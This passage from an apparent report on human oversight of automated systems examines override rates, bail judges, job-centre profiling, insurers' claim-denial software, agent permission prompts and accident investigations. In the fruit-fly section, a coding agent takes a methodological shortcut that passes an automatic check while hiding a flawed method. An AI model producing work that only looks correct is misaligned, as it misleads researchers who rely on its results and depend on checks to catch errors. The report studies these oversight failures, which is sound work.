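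| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No AI assessment of individual cases | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

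The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent. Dividing the cases between the AI and people was therefore 1.6 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone, while letting people decide every case was less accurate. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest made almost no difference.

People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was inconclusive, but the main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. When participants reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's assessments properly would add only 0.1. An earlier study found that radiologists' confidence in their own judgement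 was accurate but that they trusted the AI too little, so the best remedy may depend on the profession.

Jain and colleagues also found that dividing the work raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, when they combined the AI's verdicts on confident cases with a majority vote of human raters on the 280 uncertain ones. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when raters saw the evidence, though some of those raters had already practised the task. The researchers chose the cut-off between confident and uncertain cases using the same data on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably slightly larger than it would be elsewhere.

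Dividing the work this way can leave many confident errors unchecked. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors across 1,918 sentences, about 125 of them in the cases it decided alone.

The gain also shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web access. Sol alone would judge about 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly. Handing 13.9 per cent of them to people would still raise accuracy, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's assessments as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They also understate Sol's accuracy, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or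 ambiguous labels in the database.

### Which remedies have the most support

Ranked by the strength of the experimental evidence, the remedies come out as follows:

1. Letting the AI decide confident cases and sending people the uncertain ones. Two large experiments found similar gains in accuracy, and one of them predicted its results in advance. The method does not raise the catch rate for confident errors.
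2. Warning reviewers about particular answers, using checks by other AIs. The evidence is a single trial, but it tested physicians and included serious errors.
3. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy. The evidence on automation comes from a simulated flight task, although wider research on accountability supports it.
4. Showing evidence without the AI's verdict. This helped inexperienced raters and stopped helping once they had practised.
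5. Paying for accuracy. The results conflict, and nobody in these experiments faced the rare errors for which the theory predicts the greatest need for pay.
6. Asking reviewers to judge first. Earlier work was promising, but the heart-sound experiment found no benefit for people with medical training.

Almost none of these experiments gave reviewers an ongoing reason to approve. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy, and none of the bonus types it describes rewarded people for agreeing with the AI. Another 41 mentioned only basic pay. A flat fee gives people some reason to approve quickly, but only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how incentives might have affected their results. Agarwal and colleagues note that their participants had the same aims as the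 designer, apart from the effort involved, and leave conflicting aims to future research.

The closest test comes from a part of Beck and colleagues' experiment that did not involve bonuses. Some participants who rejected the AI's figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a correction missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. This resembles the reviewer who approves a wrong output to avoid writing a report, but the extra work was only a few seconds of typing. The central claim about misaligned interests has therefore had little testing in experiments of this kind. In a stronger test, reviewers would be paid for each case they approve, or a supervisor would question every override, while someone else bore the consequences of missed errors.

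## What override records from working systems show

At work, operators often have a reason to approve a machine's output, because overriding it may take time, require a written justification or expose them to blame if things go wrong. Courts, job centres and software companies have records of how often people override in these conditions. These records are harder to interpret than experimental results because usually nobody knows which of the machine's outputs were wrong.

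Suppose three operators each review 10,000 cases and override the machine in 100 of them.

| Operator | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Third | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Three operators have the same override rate of 1 per cent, but the first makes no mistakes, the second lets nine in ten errors through, and the third makes the results worse than they would be with no operator.

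### Bail judges and blame

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. Judges often require money for release, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, because a person in jail has no chance to show it. The detained person may lose a job and is more likely to plead guilty, but neither outcome proves that the judge was wrong. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that lenders have the same problem, since rejected applicants can't show that they would have repaid the loan.

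Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turns this into a model. A judge requires money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × judge's cost of detaining someone.

Suppose half of the defendants who need money for release can't raise it. Detaining someone brings the judge 1 unit of regret or criticism, and a bad release brings 10. The judge will then require money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5 per cent. If the legislature recommends release and this halves the blame for a bad release, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A defendant with an 8 per cent risk is now released without having to pay, even though the estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

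A change in Kentucky law made it possible to test whether judges respond to a recommendation itself or only to the risk prediction behind it. Judges could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up 90 per cent of cases. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32 per cent of cases. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so if judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

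Release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group. Some of this increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, and attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation itself for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could learn little about these defendants from the risk level that they could not see for themselves.

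The results fit the idea that the legislature took over some of the blame, but Albright did not measure blame directly, and part of the rise could have other causes. Judges now had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to decide.

A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it is more exposed to blame. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote,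 then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra agreement seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

Judges do not always follow recommendations, however. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. These findings are compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the terms of release rather than the number of people in jail.

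### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

To find out whether judges are right to override, researchers need to know what detained defendants would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this for a large mid-Atlantic city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges.

The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 18 per cent of those commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores and only 16 per cent of them had committed misconduct, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points. Because the release rates match, the comparison measures how well a judge chooses whom to release, regardless of whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's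 designers.

Nobody can observe the 16 per cent in this example, because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly what would happen if the algorithm did the same. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to a release rate of 100 per cent. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

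Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court administrator with only the override log could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant, out on pretrial release, was arrested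 for a serious violent crime. That arrest was almost irrelevant to the risk posed by the defendants they were now judging, but it may have reminded them of the harm a bad release could do.

Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The data count anyone who paid money bail as released, so in some of the overrides of recommendations to detain, the judge may have set money bail that the defendant then paid. This could help explain why judges overrode so many of these recommendations even if they mainly fear blame for bad releases, because in Albright's model a judge who demanded money escapes blame.

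The study evaluates overrides only by their effect on misconduct, which is all the law in this city allows bail judges to consider. The results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately. In a setting with several legitimate aims, such as sentencing, the same method could make a difference in values look like a lack of skill. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the best 10 per cent, so the court could not simply have let only those judges override the algorithm.

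### Caseworkers in Poland and Pennsylvania

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system calculated a score from 24 items, eight of them already on file and the rest entered by a counsellor during an interview. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which gave them access to very little help. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

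Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which is consistent with the low overall rate of 0.58 per cent. At that rate, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people would change one or two profiles.

Counsellors had little time to do more. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 13 seconds for each of the 24 items, although eight of these were already on file and didn't need to be asked. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned an override.

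Accepting a mistaken third profile could make a counsellor's job easier. One told the researchers that she did not have to take care of people in that group, which left more time for those she could help. Job centres with better employment results also received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, so overriding the profile could leave a counsellor worse off. Letting an error stand carried little risk for the counsellor, because the unemployed person had no formal right to appeal and sometimes didn't know which profile they had been given.

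The low override rate does not mean that staff thought the system was right. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, with unreliable data and a formula fitted to prior assumptions instead of results. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, holding that parliament should have decided what data it used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

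The log also does not capture all of the counsellors' influence. They decided how to phrase each question, whether to ask it and which box to tick. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds as a way of avoiding the computer's result without openly correcting it. These overrides go unrecorded, and some made things worse for the person concerned.

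The opposite happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its screeners use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

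Screeners' decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were paying some attention to its scores. Their disagreement with wrong scores would not establish this by itself, because a screener who ignored the scores completely would also disagree more often with the wrong ones. The study counts a score as wrong if it differed from what the algorithm should have produced, so its results show that screeners resisted a malfunction. The results do not show that screeners could correct the algorithm when it worked as designed, or that their decisions were better for children.

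The two groups differed most in the information they had. A screener had the caller's account, which the algorithm did not receive, and could consult the county's records on the family. If a fault left important information out of the calculation, the screener could still see that information. A Polish counsellor met the person but had entered most of the data used to calculate the score, so the counsellor had little independent evidence to check it against. The Polish ministry also refused to publish the scoring rules until a court ordered it to in 2016.

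The screeners' job was also to gather and weigh evidence about a family, whereas 69 per cent of Polish interviews in 2015 took four minutes at most. Both groups had the authority to override, and both faced some obstacle to doing so. Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval and still overrode the tool, which suggests that an extra step does not by itself stop people from objecting. The stakes probably mattered too, since a screener who wrongly dismisses a report may later learn that a child was hurt, while a Polish counsellor who accepted a wrong profile would seldom hear about it.

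This comparison can't establish which difference mattered most, since the jobs and countries differ in many other ways. It does support the argument of *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, that research on over-reliance has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the conditions in which they work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, but the Allegheny screeners did at least part of it.

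### Permission prompts and AI agents

Some of the largest records of approvals come from users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code, as described earlier, accepted nearly all of its permission prompts but rejected more than a third of its plans. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and rejecting one early saves more work. The same people may therefore be much less careful with some kinds of approval than with others.

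Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the tool run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the tool more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

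That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer refuse one, so they will sometimes interrupt instead. People who complete 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. They may give the tool harder tasks, and they may interrupt to add a request as well as to correct a mistake. Anthropic sells the tool and benefits if users need fewer prompts. To settle the matter, it would have to show how many harmful actions each group stopped and missed.

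Even a user who checks the agent's answer may approve bad work. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group.

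That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. The same method could easily have given a wrong result with another group of flies. An approval log would have recorded a correct output that was correctly approved.

Another task required agents to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher's quick test for this kind of analysis was to plot the left and right legs and see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But the plot could still look plausible when every label was attached to the wrong video frame. This could happen if an agent moved data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, without adjusting for the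 difference.

Reading everything an agent did is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their fieldwork covers a few cases in detail, all from a team whose job was to look for failures, so we can't use it to estimate how common such errors are. A laboratory that only wanted the result would have had less reason to look for them.

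### Colonoscopy after doctors grew used to AI

Operators who have lost the ability to find errors will also override less. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in 1983, and a colonoscopy study provided some of the first evidence of it from medical practice with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

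Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors there then performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

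The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the system. Anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but others may have remained.

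The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 per cent. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were working in worse conditions. Either would explain some of the fall in detection in examinations without AI.

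Critics also doubted that three months was long enough for experts to lose a skill built up over many years. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they were used to waiting for a marker on the screen. Such a change might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without AI would be no better off. A trial could separate both explanations from changes in patients and workload by giving the system to randomly chosen doctors, then testing everyone without it at intervals.

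### Telling deference from good judgement

To interpret its override rate, an organisation can start by checking a random sample of the outputs its operators accepted. In the table at the start of this section, the second operator accepted 9,900 outputs, of which 900 were wrong. A sample of 50 would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one of those errors. The third operator accepted only 100 wrong outputs, so the sample would need about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of including one. Checking the third operator's overrides would be quicker, since all of them were mistakes.

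This assumes that the person checking can recognise an error. They should judge each case before seeing the machine's answer or the operator's. Otherwise, they may defer in the same way. When the machine is an agent, they also need a record of how it reached its answer, as the fruit-fly case shows.

Re-checking doesn't work when the decision prevented the event that would have shown whether it was right. A reviewer can't tell from a detained defendant's file whether that person would have come to court. Randomly assigning cases to operators is especially valuable here, because the results of lenient operators help to show what would have happened if strict ones had been more lenient. Many organisations already distribute work almost at random and could do this analysis without changing how they assign cases, as long as they record who handled each case and what happened next.

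Faults like the one in Allegheny County offer another test. If the machine's outputs become wrong for a known set of cases, operators who use their own judgement should override those cases more often than similar ones. Operators who override at the same rate as before are either deferring to the machine or lack the information to notice the fault. A short time spent on each case can help distinguish these possibilities, since four minutes, for example, may not be enough for a proper interview. A long interview doesn't prove that the operator used their own judgement.

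None of these tests explains why an operator defers. To find out, it helps to look at how overrides change when the consequences for the operator change but the cases stay the same, as happened in Kentucky in 2011 and in the weeks before judicial elections. If overrides rise or fall with the operator's exposure to blame, better information alone will not fix the problem. An organisation also has to want to know why its operators defer, and some, such as the insurers in the next section, had a financial reason to be content with reviewers who agreed with the system.

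## Cases in which the deployer gained when reviewers agreed with the machine

Two American health insurers and a state unemployment agency provide the best-documented cases of an organisation saving or collecting money when nobody corrected its software. The cases came to light through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, which tend to expose the worst practices. They can show how an organisation's financial interest reaches individual reviewers, but not how often this happens. Many of the central claims are still in dispute.

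### Cigna's PxDx system

In many American states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna were signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a doctor for denial.

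According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended this as efficient. Processing an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor examined, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A full review would probably have cost more, so these denials would save money only if the doctors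 did very little.

Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Every case in the queue was a proposed denial, so the fastest way to clear one was to agree with the software. ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished doctors who opened files, or that the scorecards affected doctors' pay.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent to do so. At that rate, even if every denial had been wrong and every appeal had succeeded, the plans would have avoided paying 95 per cent of the claims. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The error had got past two company doctors,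 but one case can't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

Cigna responded that the coverage contained many factual errors. It describes PxDx as simple sorting software for about 50 low-cost procedures, and says it uses the software only after the patient has been treated. Cigna says that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and that physicians can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It adds that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because providers in its network should not bill them. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

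The 94 per cent figure does not address the main criticism, which is about what doctors did with the other 6 per cent of claims. Cigna says its medical directors review those claims, which contradicts Muney.

Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. When an employer funds a plan and Cigna only administers it, the employer does benefit first. But Cigna benefits too if lower costs help it win clients. When Cigna insures people itself, a denied claim reduces its own costs. Muney believed the system had saved billions of dollars.

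Patients sued, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

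This ruling interprets the plan but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because the judge had to accept the patients' account as true at that stage. The judge did examine evidence on one question and ruled for Cigna, finding that three of the six patients had never had claims denied through PxDx. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

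### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally gains when it spends less on care. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of 6 million others and estimates how long they will need nursing or rehabilitation.

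naviHealth allegedly made its staff follow these estimates. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. A lawsuit by patients' families alleges that the company also dismissed staff who departed from the predictions, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*. Thubron's *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage* reports that former employees told the news site STAT that the company's focus moved from helping patients to making money after UnitedHealth took over.

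A 1 per cent target would leave very little room for judgement. Suppose an employee manages 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target applies to the total of 1,000 days, the employee can exceed the predictions by at most 10 days across the 50 patients. One patient who needs an extra 20 days would put the employee over the target unless others left early.

Read literally, the same target would also stop staff from discharging patients too soon, so the insurer would gain from it only if the predictions were too short or staff treated them as a maximum. The families allege that the predictions were "rigid and unrealistic", but no court has decided whether they were.

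UnitedHealth's defence is that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*) that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This could be formally true even if, as alleged, employees must match the tool's predictions to avoid discipline, but the predictions would then have much the same effect as decisions.

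The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and the families say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 would not be reviewed on appeal, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published better evidence, covering 19 Medicare Advantage companies whether or not they had been sued. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of those, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that processed requests themselves and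 9 per cent for other contractors.

Across all 19 companies, patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of denials and won 95 per cent of those appeals, so at least 17 per cent of all denials were reversed. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Success rates this high suggest that many of the first decisions were wrong, though some may have been reasonable given the documents available at the time.

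These figures do not measure nH Predict's errors, because they cover admissions, while the tool estimates how long a patient will need care. High denial rates do not prove error either. NaviHealth denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials for that kind of hospital. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) describes health insurers' objections to the report on nursing facilities.

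An earlier Senate inquiry examined internal records from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the findings in *Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024). RISE Health's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation* reports that the staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents and accused the companies of replacing judgements about medical need with a financial calculation. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose each year as it introduced automation, according to Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024). This timing fits the accusation, but the increase could have other causes.

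The families' lawsuit has not reached trial. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all the allegations but admits that the plan did not cover care that Gene Lokken, the patient named in the case, received after the denial of coverage. At that point the court had not certified a class of patients.

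### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than either insurer. From October 2013 to August 2015, it let a computer system called MiDAS decide without human review whether some people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in roughly that period, and a state review of some of them found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93 per cent refers to decisions made by the computer, according to the Associated Press (2017).

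The agency acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people when it ran without human involvement. Government Technology reports that about 28,000 other fraud findings involved some human work and had a lower but still significant error rate. The staff may have prevented some errors, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have had easier ones.

The agency had a financial interest in these findings. Michigan law allowed it to demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit, and the penalties went into a fund that helped pay to run the agency. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency stood to lose income by correcting errors, though this does not prove that officials tolerated them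 for the money.

Accused people were also in a poor position to correct the system's errors. The state's auditor found in 2016 that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing them of fraud. By then the agency had promised that employees would double-check the computer's findings.

Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled the case for $20 million later that year.

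### How the deployer's interest reaches the operator

Under the break-even rule for checking, an operator's decision depends on what they personally gain or lose, which a deployer can change through targets and working conditions. A Cigna doctor could therefore have a reason to agree with the machine without wanting a patient's claim to fail, as could a naviHealth employee who did not care about UnitedHealth's profits.

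Speed targets discourage reviewers from looking for errors. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a Cigna doctor could clear 3,000 claims an hour. A doctor who spent five minutes on each would clear 12 and would look very slow on the monthly scorecard. Batch approval adds to the difference, because a doctor could sign 50 denials at once but would have to open a separate file to question any one of them. Similarly, the Polish job-centre counsellors had to type a justification each time they overrode the machine.

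Discipline works differently, because it can affect operators who have already found an error. If the allegations against naviHealth are true, an employee who knew a patient needed another week of care would risk their job by supporting it.

Because few people appeal, operators also seldom learn about their mistakes. In van Terheyden's case, the second review and the final one each went to someone other than the doctor who had signed the first denial. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, and one described it as very frustrating.

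### Whether the reviewers were merely overloaded

ProPublica's figures for Cigna are rough evidence against the simpler explanation that reviewers made mistakes because they had too much work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that took about 40 hours, or less than an hour per working day, so keeping up with the queue did not take the doctor all day.

However, the doctor could not have reviewed the claims properly even by working harder, because two months of full-time work would have allowed only about ten seconds per claim. To spend five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, Cigna would have needed roughly 74 doctors working on nothing else. Muney said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors, and rejected it as inefficient. The doctors lacked the capacity to review the claims because of how Cigna had chosen to save money.

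The evidence on naviHealth is less clear. Hurried or badly trained reviewers could have produced many of the denials that insurers later reversed, and the inspector general questioned whether contractors were getting enough training and oversight. But overload would not explain a target for matching the software's predictions, or discipline for missing that target. The records the court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose may help show how the company used the predictions.

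Overload is most plausible in Michigan, where older cases made up a third of the agency's workload in 2014. It could explain why the agency wanted automation and why its staff missed errors, but not why the agency penalised people before anyone had checked the computer's findings. The agency could have delayed the penalties until staff had time to check.

A deployer's response to a problem is also informative. When requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote agents in San Francisco, the company had to suspend its service, so it had a strong reason to fix the backlog. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade by 2023, and the lack of individual review was saving money. Cigna could reply that it had nothing to fix because the denials were correct. Independent doctors could test this by checking a random sample of the denied claims.

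## What accident investigations found

Fatal crashes often leave a fuller record of a handoff than denied insurance claims do. Vehicle computers log what the machine detected and when it warned the operator, and a camera may show where the operator was looking. Investigators can then trace the failure to decisions companies made months or years earlier. In the United States, the NTSB looks for causes rather than legal fault, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

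### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by adding its own sensors and software to a Volvo SUV. An operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and a camera that faced the operator.

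| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
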